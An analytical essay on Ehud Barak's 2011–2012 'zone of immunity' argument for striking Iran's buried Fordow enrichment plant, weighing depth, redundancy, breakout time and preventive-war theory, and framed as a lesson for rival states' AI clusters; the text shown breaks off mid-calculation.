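# Israel's "zone of immunity" argument about Iran's buried enrichment sites, and what it implies for AI clusters

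## What was Iran building at Fordow, and why did its location matter?

From November 2011, Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, used the phrase "zone of immunity" for the point after which a military strike could no longer significantly delay Iran's nuclear programme. Through 2012 he argued that Iran was close to that point, and that Israel had to act early or lose the choice. Much of his case rested on the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran built in tunnels inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Israel and its allies suspected that Iran wanted nuclear weapons, or at least the ability to make them quickly, while Iran maintained that its programme was peaceful. Rival states are now assembling AI clusters, large groups of chips used to train and run AI models, and a state that fears a rival's project may similarly wonder how long it will still be able to stop it.

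### Enrichment, centrifuges and breakout time

Natural uranium is almost entirely the isotope uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, some research reactors need just under 20 percent, and a weapon takes about 90 percent.

The two isotopes are chemically the same and differ in mass by little more than 1 percent, which makes them hard to separate. Iran used gas centrifuges to do this. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a cylinder spinning at very high speed. Molecules with the heavier isotope drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas to the next.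 Each cascade at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, held 164 centrifuges, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and most of the effort comes early. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 3.5 percent uranium-235, a plant must remove about 800 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves the seven among 200. Going on to 20 percent removes about 165 more and leaves the seven among 35. The last step, to roughly 90 percent, removes only 27. The newspaper Iran Times used this kind of count when it reported that 97 percent of the unwanted atoms are gone at 19.75 percent.

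Counting atoms makes the last stage of enrichment, from 20 to 90 percent, look easier than it is. Each pass through a centrifuge multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about the same small factor. That ratio must rise about 35-fold between natural uranium and 20 percent, and about 36-fold between 20 and 90 percent, so the two stages take about the same number of passes. The second stage takes less work because so little gas is left to process. Engineers therefore measure enrichment in separative work, which accounts for both the quantity of gas and the degree of separation. By this measure, *The Challenge of Containing Iran's Enrichment Activities*, by Simon Henderson and the former head of IAEA inspections in Iran, Olli Heinonen, puts uranium at 3.5 percent about 75 percent of the way to weapons grade. *What is the zone of immunity?*, by the analyst Shashank Joshi for the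 Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, puts uranium at 20 percent about nine-tenths of the way.

For this reason, a stock of 20 percent uranium worried Iran's opponents far more than the same weight of reactor fuel. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *Will Iran Give Up Twenty Percent Enrichment* estimated that 130 kilograms at 20 percent would cut Iran's breakout time by more than half. In January 2012, the journalist Ronen Bergman wrote in The New York Times' *Will Israel Attack Iran?* that Iran had about 80 kilograms of the roughly 230 he thought one bomb would take. He also reported that Iran had five tons of low-enriched uranium, enough for five or six bombs if enriched further.

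Even with enough enriched uranium, Iran would still need time to build a weapon. Bergman reported a belief that Iran's scientists expected to need nine months from the order to build a first device, and six more to make it small enough for a missile. Joshi estimated that building a device would take a year or so once the uranium was ready.

### Preventive attack and its precedents

Bergman wrote that Israel was considering a "pre-emptive" attack, but strategists would usually call it preventive, because it was meant to stop Iran from gaining a nuclear weapons capability later. A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the enemy is about to launch, and nobody was arguing that Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, was about to use one against Israel.

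Israel had carried out two such strikes on nuclear sites, each against a single above-ground reactor. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor outside Baghdad, after Israel learned that fuel rods were about to go into the core. In September 2007 they destroyed a reactor under construction in Syria's eastern desert.

### From Natanz to Fordow

Natanz was already a harder problem than Osirak, but a manageable one. American, British and Israeli intelligence services discovered the plant in 2002. Some in Israel's security establishment wanted to bomb it at once, Bergman reports, but Prime Minister Ariel Sharon did not authorise an attack. Instead, the information reached an Iranian dissident group, which made it public, and IAEA inspectors followed. The plant's centrifuge halls are only eight metres underground, according to *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard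 and Hannah, 2022).

Natanz was also large and closely monitored. In early November 2009 the IAEA counted 3,936 centrifuges enriching uranium there and another 4,756 installed but not enriching. Its inspectors had made 31 unannounced visits since March 2007, and their samples showed no uranium enriched beyond the declared limit of 5 percent.

Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant in a letter dated 21 September 2009. Western intelligence services had already found it, and four days after the letter the leaders of the United States, Britain and France made it public. Inspectors first visited on 26 and 27 October. The site, about 20 kilometres north of Qom, was at an advanced stage of construction, with pipes and mounting pads in place but no centrifuges yet. Iran was fitting it out for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades. It planned to install its basic model, the IR-1, and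 said it could refit the plant for more advanced types later.

Iran explained the location in another letter that October. It said Natanz was among the places that foreign powers had threatened to attack, so its atomic energy organisation had asked for a protected "contingency" site, so that enrichment "shall not be suspended in the case of any military attack". On this account, Fordow was a backup, and the threats against Natanz, which was exposed, had helped lead Iran to build a plant inside a mountain, where it was much harder to hit.

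Parts of that account are doubtful. Iran said construction began in the second half of 2007. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) places the start after January 2006 and before June 2007, and the IAEA had images of building work at the site from as early as 2002 to 2004. The earlier work need not contradict Iran, which described Fordow as one of several shelters it had already prepared. According to a diplomatic source in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials said they had changed the number of centrifuges per cascade to fit the available space, and argued that the resulting odd size showed the tunnels had not been designed for enrichment.

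Iran had more difficulty explaining why it had kept the plant secret. Under an arrangement it accepted in 2003, Iran had to give the IAEA design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear plant. Iran stopped applying this rule in March 2007 and said it was no longer bound by it. The IAEA disagreed, and found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations even if it had decided to build Fordow when it said it had.

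The size of the plant fed suspicion too. Three thousand centrifuges are too few to keep a power reactor fuelled, as Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* pointed out, but they could produce highly enriched uranium. American officials also said the tunnels lay on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Stronger evidence emerged in 2018, when Israel displayed documents taken from an Iranian archive. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, matched a drawing among them to Fordow's tunnel entrances. They concluded that the site originated in the AMAD project, Iran's earlier weapons programme, and that Iran had meant to make weapons-grade uranium there in secret. The documents came through a government with a strong interest in that conclusion, but others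 can check the match with the tunnels.

Once inspectors were visiting, Fordow could no longer serve as a secret plant. Iran continued the project and had changed its declared purpose three times by February 2012, according to *February 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* (Peter Crail and Kimball, 2012). The 2009 letter had described a pilot plant enriching to no more than 5 percent. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent at Natanz in February 2010, and in 2011 it announced that it would move this work to Fordow. Enrichment started there around the turn of the year, and the IAEA confirmed it on 9 January 2012 (MEED, *Iran's uranium enrichment escalates tensions with West*, 2012).

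Iran said it needed the uranium enriched to 20 percent to fuel a research reactor in Tehran that makes isotopes for treating cancer. In *The 20 Percent Solution*, Heinonen (2012) suggested that Iran could get the isotopes faster through a deal that might include a modern research reactor from abroad.

By November 2012, Fordow held 2,784 centrifuges, its full capacity, according to IAEA figures in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*. Only 696 of them, a quarter, were enriching uranium. Iran was now doing much of its most sensitive work, enrichment to 20 percent, under a mountain in a plant far smaller than Natanz.

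### Rock cover and the bombs available

Outside estimates of Fordow's depth ranged from 67 to nearly 100 metres. Israeli intelligence estimated 220 feet (67 metres), according to Bergman, and Joshi gave 80 metres. Yaakov Katz wrote "close to 100 meters" in *Barak*, a February 2012 Jerusalem Post report. The National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted (2012), cited UN inspectors as saying that some of the bunkers were up to 300 feet (about 91 metres) deep.

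The depth estimates may differ partly because a tunnel under a ridge has more rock above it at some points than at others. The depth was still uncertain in 2025, when Ynetnews quoted Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, who had been inside, as putting it at nearly a kilometre, far from every other estimate here.

Rock protects a site in two ways. It limits how far a burrowing bomb can get before it stops or explodes, and it weakens the shock from the explosion. The geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz explained in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025) that the shock fades quickly as it travels through rock. Fordow's position directly under the ridge probably maximized this effect. The same report cited a 2005 study that found digging deeper is cheaper than building a weapon to reach deeper.

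Israel's heaviest bombs of this type could not penetrate nearly deep enough to reach Fordow. An earlier RUSI analysis described guided weapons with 2,130-kilogram warheads, designed for targets under thirty metres of earth or six metres of concrete. On paper, thirty metres is more than enough for the halls at Natanz, but it is less than half the lowest estimate of Fordow's depth. Fordow is also covered by mountain rock, which stops a bomb sooner than earth does.

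The United States had a much larger bomb, the Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP), which weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes). The first MOPs had just entered service when the Oxford Research Group (2012) described the weapon that September. The War Zone's *Iranian Underground Nuclear Facility May Be A Hard Target* reports that, according to the American military, the MOP can penetrate at most around 60 metres, but says it is unclear whether that figure allows for reinforced concrete. The Oxford group's figure for concrete was far lower, at nearly 20 metres.

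Sixty metres is close to the Israeli depth estimate but well short of the others. In January 2012 Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, acknowledged that the bomb had shortcomings against Iran's deepest bunkers. The Pentagon, which had already spent 330 million dollars on about twenty of the bombs, asked Congress for another 82 million to improve them.

However, bombing might disable the plant without reaching the centrifuges. The blog Unredacted cites American officials who told the Washington Post that a campaign lasting several days would probably make Fordow unusable. It also warns that outsiders might be unable to tell afterwards how much of the plant had survived.

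So American planners had reason to doubt what their bomb, the MOP, would do at Fordow, and they would not find out until they used it there in June 2025. Israel could not have used the MOP in 2012. The United States had not supplied it to any other country, and it needs a heavy bomber such as the B-2, while Israel's long-range force consisted of F-15 and F-16 fighters.

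## What exactly did Barak claim, and was the idea coherent?

Barak described the zone of immunity many times between November 2011 and October 2012 but never gave it a fixed definition. His descriptions differed on what would protect Iran's programme and which countries would lose the ability to attack it.

### Barak's statements, November 2011 to October 2012

On 20 November 2011, in CNN's *New Phase of Global Geopolitics; Interview with Ehud Barak*, Barak said it would take "probably three quarters" of a year "before no one can do anything practically about it". Pressed on the date, he said it might be two quarters or three, but not two or three years. His reason was that Iran was building redundancy by spreading its programme over more sites "with many more hidden elements", according to the advance transcript quoted in The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*. He did not mention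 Fordow or its depth. He said Iran would not yet have a nuclear device when it reached that point, but its programme would have too many redundancies for anyone to block it.

In January 2012 Barak told Bergman, for The New York Times, that at some moment in the coming year it would become impossible to cause "a significant delay" by surgical means: "Not for us, not for Europe and not for the United States." In explaining the term, Bergman listed Iran's accumulated knowledge first, followed by its raw materials, experience and equipment, and the spread of material among underground sites. Together, he wrote, these would mean that an attack could no longer "derail" the project. According to the same article, Israel had about nine months and the United States about fifteen, so even by that account the two countries would lose their chance at different times.

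Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Barak said that Iran was "drifting into what we call an immunity zone". The remark appears in AIJAC's *Israel and the Iranian nuclear issue* (2012), a bulletin from an Australian group that promotes ties with Israel.

Depth became prominent on 2 February, when Barak addressed Israel's annual security conference at Herzliya. Katz reported that Barak warned Iran's facilities would soon be too heavily fortified for a strike to succeed, and Katz linked the warning to Iran's decision to start up Fordow. According to The Independent's *Israel calls for attack on Iran 'before it is too late'*, Barak said Iran would soon be able to complete its programme "without any effective intervention". The news agency JTA noted that he switched from Hebrew to English to stress that "later is too late".

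Katz reported that Barak had previously said no conventional strike could destroy Fordow, which weakens this version of the claim. If Barak was right, the plant was already immune, and its depth could not explain why Israel still had some months left. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran 'zone of immunity' resonating with world* avoided this problem by saying that Iran would enter the zone once it had moved everything it needed for a weapon further underground.

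By spring Barak had become vaguer about the date. "Every quarter it becomes shorter by a quarter," he said on 8 April in CNN's *Interview with Ehud Barak; Interview with Philip Coggan; Interview With Leymah Gbowee* (2012). By his November estimate, Israel had four or five months left at most, but he now said only that the remaining time was not a matter of weeks or of years. When the presenter, Fareed Zakaria, inferred a limit of nine to twelve months, Barak objected that this went well beyond what he had said.

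Barak gave his fullest list on 30 July, in CNN's *Interview with Israeli Defense Minister Ehud Barak* (2012). He said Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, wanted more low-enriched and medium-enriched uranium, more centrifuges, more sites and better protection. With these, Khamenei could reach a point beyond which Israel "might not be technically capable of launching a surgical operation". Barak added that "the United States can do more". But a week later, Muhammad Sahimi's press roundup for the website Tehran Bureau (2012) quoted another recent remark, in which Barak said that "neither Israel and probably not even America" would be able to stop Iran surgically.

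In August the newspaper Haaretz interviewed an unnamed "decision-maker". The columnist Vic Rosenthal (2012), in *Barak and Barack*, identified him as Barak, and Common Dreams (2012) also wrote that Barak had apparently given the interview. The decision-maker said that Iran was "not yet approaching the immunity zone" for the Americans, because they had larger bombs and bombers and could repeat an attack many times, but that Israel could soon lose its chance to attack.

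These statements cannot all be right. In November 2011 Barak said that within about nine months "no one" would be able to act. Nine months later the decision-maker, if that was Barak, said the Americans were not even close to that point. The first claim gives any country that can act a reason to do so now, before it loses the ability. On the second, the United States can wait, and Israel, which would lose the ability sooner, has to decide whether to rely on it.

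Late in October, Barak told Britain's Daily Telegraph that the crisis had receded. Iran had turned more than a third of its uranium enriched to 20 percent into reactor fuel, which he said delayed the "moment of truth" by eight to ten months. He said the crisis would otherwise "probably" have come to a head before the American election in November, according to the version the Carnegie Endowment reprinted as *Israel Says Iran Has Pulled Back From the Brink of Nuclear Weapon* (2012).

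Rosenthal found Barak's August argument sound but saw that the October one did not follow from it. Making reactor fuel does not weaken the rock over Fordow or reduce the number of sites. If immunity depended only on fortification and dispersal, Iran was still approaching it as fast as before. Barak's new estimate makes sense only if the size of the uranium stock also mattered, or if he was now counting the time to a bomb instead of the time to immunity.

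### Joshi's critique

Shashank Joshi's September 2012 RUSI analysis is the most careful examination of the idea from that time. Joshi wrote it in response to an IAEA report of 30 August that showed rapid growth at Fordow.

Joshi began with the word "derail", which he took from Bergman. If it means ending the programme for good, Iran was already in the zone. General Martin Dempsey, the most senior American officer, had said in August that an Israeli attack would "clearly delay but probably not destroy" the programme. If "derail" means delay, Joshi argued, the concept explains very little unless someone specifies how long the delay must be.

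Barak himself answered half of this objection. He had spoken to Bergman of "a significant delay", not of ending the programme. When CNN asked him in April whether a strike could end it, he replied that there were "no perfect solutions" (*Interview with Ehud Barak*, 2012). But he never said in these interviews how long a significant delay was, and Israelis disagreed widely about how much delay a strike would bring. Bergman reported a belief in Israel that its air force could set Iran back by three to five years. Rafi Eitan, a former cabinet minister and veteran of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told him it would be "not even three months", because Iran would simply rebuild the entrances to its underground sites. If Israel needed a delay of at least one year to justify an attack, Iran was still well outside the zone by the first estimate but had entered it long before by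 Eitan's.

Joshi then asked why the effect of a strike should be shrinking. People who used the phrase usually pointed to the hardening of Fordow, the growing stock of enriched uranium, and the growing number of centrifuges, often without separating the three.

Of these, only hardening directly helps a site withstand attack. Most people also seemed to have hardening in mind, since they often said the zone would begin later for the United States, which had stronger bombs. But Joshi found almost no evidence that Iran was strengthening Fordow, apart from a few unsourced sentences in news reports. Depth can make a site hard to destroy, but Fordow was about as deep in September as it had been in January, so its depth could not have made it harder to destroy over those months.

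Joshi noted that Iran's total of uranium enriched to 20 percent had doubled since February, to 189.4 kilograms, and that the number of centrifuges installed at Fordow had doubled since May, to 2,140. Both figures make the growth look more threatening than it was. The 189.4 kilograms was all the 20 percent uranium Iran had ever produced. It had converted, or was converting, 97.9 kilograms of this to reactor fuel, which left about 91 kilograms, too little for one bomb even after further enrichment.

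That remaining stock was essentially the same as in May, according to *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* (Collina and Kimball, 2012). Iran had produced another 43.8 kilograms since then, by the IAEA's count, but conversion to fuel had used up roughly all of it. The added centrifuges were not yet enriching uranium, and 696 of the 2,140 at Fordow were running.

Still, Iran could switch on idle centrifuges, and Joshi acknowledged that it could recover the uranium from the fuel, though with much more difficulty. Critical Threats' *Iran Expanding Nuclear Enrichment Capacity and Stockpiles* (2012) therefore described the expansion at Fordow as a way for Iran to cut the time it would need to make fuel for a weapon.

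A shorter breakout time differs from protection against attack, but Joshi identified two ways it might provide that protection. A larger programme might still have enough left after a strike to make a bomb, or a faster one might finish before anyone could stop it.

### Surviving a strike

Suppose Iran has a stock *S* of enriched uranium and a strike destroys a fraction *d* of it. Iran can still make a bomb if the remainder, (1 − *d*) × *S*, is at least *B*, the amount one bomb requires. If the strike destroys 80 percent, Iran must have started with enough for at least five bombs to have enough left for one. A strike that would stop a small programme can therefore leave a larger one with enough uranium for a bomb.

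Iran's usable 20 percent uranium did not meet this test in August 2012, because the whole stock was less than one bomb's worth. Its low-enriched uranium came closer. By Bergman's count, Iran had enough for five or six bombs, so a strike that destroyed 80 percent would have left enough for about one. Iran would then have had to enrich the remainder to weapons grade in whatever centrifuges survived.

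Joshi doubted that Israeli planners could think in such fractions. Nobody knew whether a bomb would reach Fordow's halls or only block the entrances, so an attacker could not count on destroying 60 or 80 percent of the contents. It would need to expect to disable nearly everything, because a partial success might leave an angry Iran still able to make weapons-grade uranium quickly. If a strike on Fordow would either disable the plant or largely fail, another 1,076 centrifuges in the same halls would make little difference to its chances of success.

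This is a good argument about one plant. It has less force against the claim Barak made in November 2011, which was about the number of sites. Suppose that an attack destroys any given site with probability 0.9, that the result at one site does not affect the others, and that Iran can continue with any site that survives. If there is one site, the attack stops the programme with probability 0.9. If there are five, it has to succeed five times:

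0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The attack now fails about two times in five, although no site is stronger than before. To restore an overall success probability of 0.9, the attacker would need about a 0.98 probability of destroying each site. Adding sites can therefore close the window for an attack even if none is buried deeper.

The example assumes that the attacks on each site succeed or fail independently. If every attack uses the same type of bomb, and that bomb either works against this kind of target or doesn't, the attacks will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the probability of destroying all five sites stays at 0.9.

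Secrecy has the opposite effect, because an attacker cannot bomb a site it does not know about. If one hidden plant can carry on the work, the probability of stopping the programme is zero, however well the strikes on known sites go. The "hidden elements" were therefore potentially the strongest part of Barak's claim, but outsiders could not check them.

The redundancy that outsiders could see was modest. Iran had declared 16 nuclear facilities and nine other locations, all in hospitals, to the IAEA, but it was enriching uranium only at Natanz and Fordow. If a strike has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of two sites, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 0.81 chance of succeeding at both. If the chance at Fordow is only 0.3, the chance of succeeding at both drops to 0.27. Unless Iran had another plant in secret, the redundancy argument in 2012 therefore depended mostly on the protection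 Fordow got from being inside a mountain.

### Outrunning detection

The other route to immunity is speed. Iran might take its enriched uranium to a secret site and finish the work there, or enrich it to weapons grade at Fordow and then move the product. In either case Iran does not have to withstand an attack, because the material is gone before the attack comes. This works only if

breakout time < time to detect the breakout + time to respond

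Some contemporaries seem to have understood the zone this way. RUSI's *How Israelis Differ on Dealing with Iran* recounts a February 2012 report that Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, thought Israel was likely to strike that spring. The report described the zone as one in which Iran could "commence building a nuclear bomb".

Joshi judged that Iran was far from meeting this condition. IAEA inspectors visited often, sometimes with only two hours' notice. The agency's seals, cameras and similar measures covered all the installed centrifuge cascades at the declared enrichment plants, and all the nuclear material there except small quantities such as waste and samples. Iran was still using its older, slower centrifuges, and Joshi judged that breakout would take months, far longer than the inspectors would plausibly need to notice it. If it had taken three months, for example, and the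 inspectors had noticed after two weeks, other states would have had about eleven weeks to respond. After breakout, Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into a working device.

Iran could have tried to slow detection by expelling the inspectors, but that would have been a warning too. Joshi thought it would probably provoke a serious American-led military campaign. He added that as Iran's breakout time shortened, a smaller loss of access might be enough to provoke an attack. On this view, a state may be in more danger for a while as it approaches the condition for immunity.

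Know-how also affects the timing, because research on weapon design could shorten the stage after enrichment. In August 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who allegedly ran Iran's secret weapons programme until 2003, had returned to work. Joshi saw no evidence that such research had shortened the whole process enough for Iran to finish before being detected, and he took the discovery of Fakhrizadeh's return as a sign of how much outsiders could see. That inference is weaker than the rest of his case, because outsiders could have noticed his return and still missed much else.

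For Barak, a more important limit of the test is that early detection helps only a state that can act effectively on the warning. Joshi assumed that the United States would respond, and by this measure Iran was plainly not immune to a US attack. Israel might have had the same eleven weeks of warning but no bomb that could reach Fordow's halls.

### The best reply open to Barak

Joshi concluded that unless someone specified the invulnerability in far more detail, the zone was mainly a rhetorical device, used partly to persuade Israel's allies to tighten sanctions. The best reply to him is that although Fordow's depth was constant, more of the programme was moving inside.

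Between May and August 2012, the number of installed centrifuges rose from 9,156 to 9,330 at Natanz and from 1,064 to 2,140 at Fordow, according to *IAEA Report No Game Changer, Shows Incremental Advancement of Iran's Program* (Loehrke and Cochran, 2012). Fordow's share of the total rose from about 10 percent to about 19 percent. Iran was also doing much of its enrichment to 20 percent there. A strike that wrecked Natanz but left Fordow working would therefore have set Iran back less in August than in May, though neither site had become harder to hit.

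Joshi considered depth and growth separately, and each looks weak alone. Together they give a workable definition, in which Iran enters the zone when the sites Israel cannot destroy could by themselves produce a bomb about as soon as the whole programme could. This describes a real change that outsiders could partly measure. The change also has a natural end, because once Fordow was full, as it was by November, further growth would have required faster machines or another protected site.

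Dennis Ross, President Obama's leading adviser on Iran until the end of 2011, defended a looser version of the claim in an interview reprinted in AIJAC's *Israel's deliberations on Iran military strike* (2012). He thought that talk of a date created "a kind of false precision". As he understood Barak, an Israeli strike was becoming steadily less effective as Iran accumulated uranium, added facilities and hardened them, but there was no day on which Iran would suddenly become immune. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) described the zone in similarly modest terms, as the point after which a strike would be "more complicated and less effective".

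In Ross's version, the zone begins when the delay a strike would cause falls below the shortest delay that would justify attacking. This is coherent. Depth, redundancy and know-how can all reduce the delay at the same time, so Barak did not have to choose between them.

Barak did need a value for *D*\*. A gradual decline gives no deadline until someone says how much delay is enough, and Barak gave deadlines without saying how much. Engineers and intelligence officers cannot supply that figure on their own, because it depends on how damaging the war would be and what might happen in the time gained. Two ministers who read the same intelligence could reasonably place the start of the zone a year or more apart. Joshi's criticism therefore weakens Barak's particular deadlines more than it weakens the general idea.

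### The lost red line

Micah Zenko, in *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?*, raised a different objection. American officials believed that only Khamenei could decide to build a nuclear weapon and that he had not yet done so. His order would be a distinct event that American intelligence could watch for.

In his CNN interview of 30 July, Barak agreed that Khamenei had not given the order. Barak said Khamenei believed that foreign intelligence services had penetrated his system and would learn of an order, which might lead to an attack, so he meant to reach the zone of immunity before giving it. If Washington accepted this argument, Zenko wrote, "a distinct and identifiable redline" would no longer exist. An attack would target a capability that might one day lead to a weapon, behind an "ill-defined" zone, rather than an actual weapons programme.

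Zenko treated Barak's explanation as new, but Barak had said much the same to CNN on 19 April. He said then that Khamenei had probably given no order, and that the only reason was his fear of an American or other response.

Barak's reasoning is valid if he was right about Khamenei. A warning helps only if there is still time to act, and a leader who waits until he is safe will give no such warning. Barak made a similar point when he called for faster and stronger sanctions, in remarks carried by The Forward. He said Israel could not wait to see whether Iran had a bomb, asking, "What if by then we will not be able to act?"

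The same account of Khamenei also supports waiting. If he held back because he feared discovery and attack, the threat was deterring him. CNN's Christiane Amanpour put part of this argument to Barak in April, suggesting that the pressure must be working. He answered that the sanctions were quite effective but "still far away from working". The account also fits awkwardly with Barak's warning about hidden sites, because it implies that Khamenei had a high opinion of foreign intelligence. Both could be true if Khamenei overestimated what foreign spies knew, but Barak did not argue that.

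A vague line also leaves the other side with no clear way to avoid crossing it. Iran's leaders could avoid ordering a bomb, but they could not tell how many more centrifuges would take them into a zone that Barak himself described differently from month to month.

Barak chose to be specific in a CNN interview on 8 April, when he listed what a deal with Iran should require. Iran would stop enriching to 20 percent, send abroad all its 20 percent uranium and all but a few hundred kilograms of its 3.5 percent uranium, close Fordow, and accept tighter inspections. Inspectors could have checked each condition, so the list would have made a much clearer red line than the zone of immunity, but Iran had already crossed it.

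## Why does a closing window argue for striking early?

In January 2012 Barak told Bergman, for The New York Times, that Israel would attack only if its leaders could answer yes to three groups of questions, which he called ability, legitimacy and necessity. Ability covered whether Israel could damage Iran's nuclear sites badly enough to cause a major delay, and whether its army and people could withstand the counterattack. Legitimacy meant open or tacit support, above all from the United States. Necessity covered whether Israel had exhausted every other way of containing the threat and, if so, whether this was the last opportunity for an attack.

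The zone of immunity bears on the question about the last opportunity. Without it, the necessity test favours patience, because force is not a last resort while sanctions or sabotage might still work. But if the window is closing, the last opportunity may come before anyone knows whether sanctions have failed. Israel would then have to attack without being sure that it needed to, or give up the option. One senior Israeli security source told Bergman that sanctions therefore had to reach their peak at once, so that they could be fully tried before the window closed.

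Barak's tests also become harder to pass together over time. By his account, Israel's ability to do damage was falling, while the case for necessity could only grow as talks and sanctions failed, so an attack would work best when the case for it was weakest. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, which discusses a possible later attack by the United States and Israel, advises governments to wait until force is the last resort. That is good advice for a state that will still be able to strike at that point, but Barak claimed that Israel would not be able to.

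The argument for striking early needs four premises. Iran is likely to get a bomb if nobody stops it. A nuclear-armed Iran would be much worse for Israel than a war now. Israel could delay the bomb for a long time by striking now, but not by striking later. And Israel can't rely on anyone else to stop Iran once its own chance has passed. If all four are true, Israel should strike before the window closes, even if Iran is years away from a bomb and has not decided to build one.

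### The theory of preventive war

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up this kind of reasoning as "better now than later". A state that expects a rival to grow stronger fears having to make ever larger concessions or fight later on worse terms. Even a limited shift in power can prompt an attack if it takes the rival across an important military threshold, such as the nuclear threshold, which is Levy's clearest example.

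War harms both sides, so there should be some agreement they would both prefer to fighting. The rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, and the other could then leave it alone. But James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such a promise may be worthless, because once the rising state is stronger, it gains by breaking its word, and no higher authority can hold it to the bargain. He calls this a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to states racing to build advanced AI.

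In Fearon's model, states A and B divide something worth 1 in every period. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on. A would win a war today with probability *p*₁, and from the next period onwards with a higher probability, *p*₂. War costs B an amount *c*, and δ is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. B attacks now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

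For example, let δ be 0.9, which makes the whole stream of benefits worth 10. A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and war would reduce B's payoff by 2. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period. After that, A can demand 0.8 of the benefits in every period, because B would do no better by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8 to B, so B attacks.

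Yet both would gain from a permanent 60-40 split in B's favor. B would get 6 instead of 5, and A would get 4 instead of 3 minus its own costs of war. They cannot agree to this split because B knows that A will ask for 80 percent as soon as it can.

Fearon infers that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects its rival to attack. Several of Barak's reasons fit this well. He told Bergman that a nuclear Iran could treat an attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group it supported, as an attack on itself. Israel might still fight Hezbollah, he said, but the threat "would definitely restrict our range of operations". Netanyahu, the prime minister, compared Iran's president to Hitler, a parallel Barak rejected. Both men could support a strike even though they had different views of how much Israel stood to lose without one.

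Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single step by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. If both sides are patient and war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, war becomes unavoidable only when the rising state's chance of victory jumps by more than 25 percentage points. If the same change comes in small steps, the two sides can adjust their bargain along the way.

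The theory therefore gives Israel a much stronger reason to fight if it faces Barak's deadline than if it faces Ross's gradual decline. At Barak's deadline, Israel would suddenly lose its ability to threaten the programme, and that loss could itself be a large, rapid shift in power, well before Iran had a bomb. In Ross's account, a strike would only become a little less useful each month.

A rising state can also avoid Fearon's problem by limiting its own new strength so that it isn't attacked. Barak's terms of April 2012 would have required Iran to do this by sending uranium abroad and closing Fordow, steps it could not have reversed quickly. Alternatively, the declining state can commit to fight later if its rival exploits its new strength. Once Israel's window closed, its strike would no longer work and it could not credibly make that threat, so the United States would have to make it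 instead.

Fearon and Powell assume that each side knows what the other is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, which a rival may not see. The West German and Japanese economies grew rapidly relative to America's in the 1980s, but neither country built a powerful military or went nuclear (Political Violence at a Glance, *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*). If a rival can see a state's investment in arms, the threat of preventive war deters that investment and peace holds. A state may try to arm in secret if its rival can't see the investment, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Iran in 2012 was somewhere between the two cases, because inspectors were watching Natanz and Fordow but Iran had begun both in secret.

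Secrecy need not lead to an early attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and, if they reach no deal, attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. The state may notice too late, or attack over progress that was not real. If Israel followed Barak's argument, it would give up this period of watching. A state that must decide years before a bomb is likely has less evidence, so it is more likely to fight an unnecessary war.

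A closed window would also make a late deal harder to enforce. In separate work on agreements to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one either when a programme is rudimentary or later, when it seems close to success. The threat of immediate conflict enforces the later deal, and Israel could not make that threat against sites it could no longer damage.

### A numerical illustration

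A small model with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on what a state will be able to do later. Suppose a nuclear-armed Iran would cause Israel 100 units of harm, and a strike would cause Israel 20 whether or not it works. If Israel waits, the danger passes peacefully with probability *q*, for example because sanctions succeed or Khamenei never orders a bomb.

Israel's strike works with probability 0.5 now and 0 later. If it strikes now, it pays 20 for the attack and still has a 0.5 chance of losing 100:

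20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70

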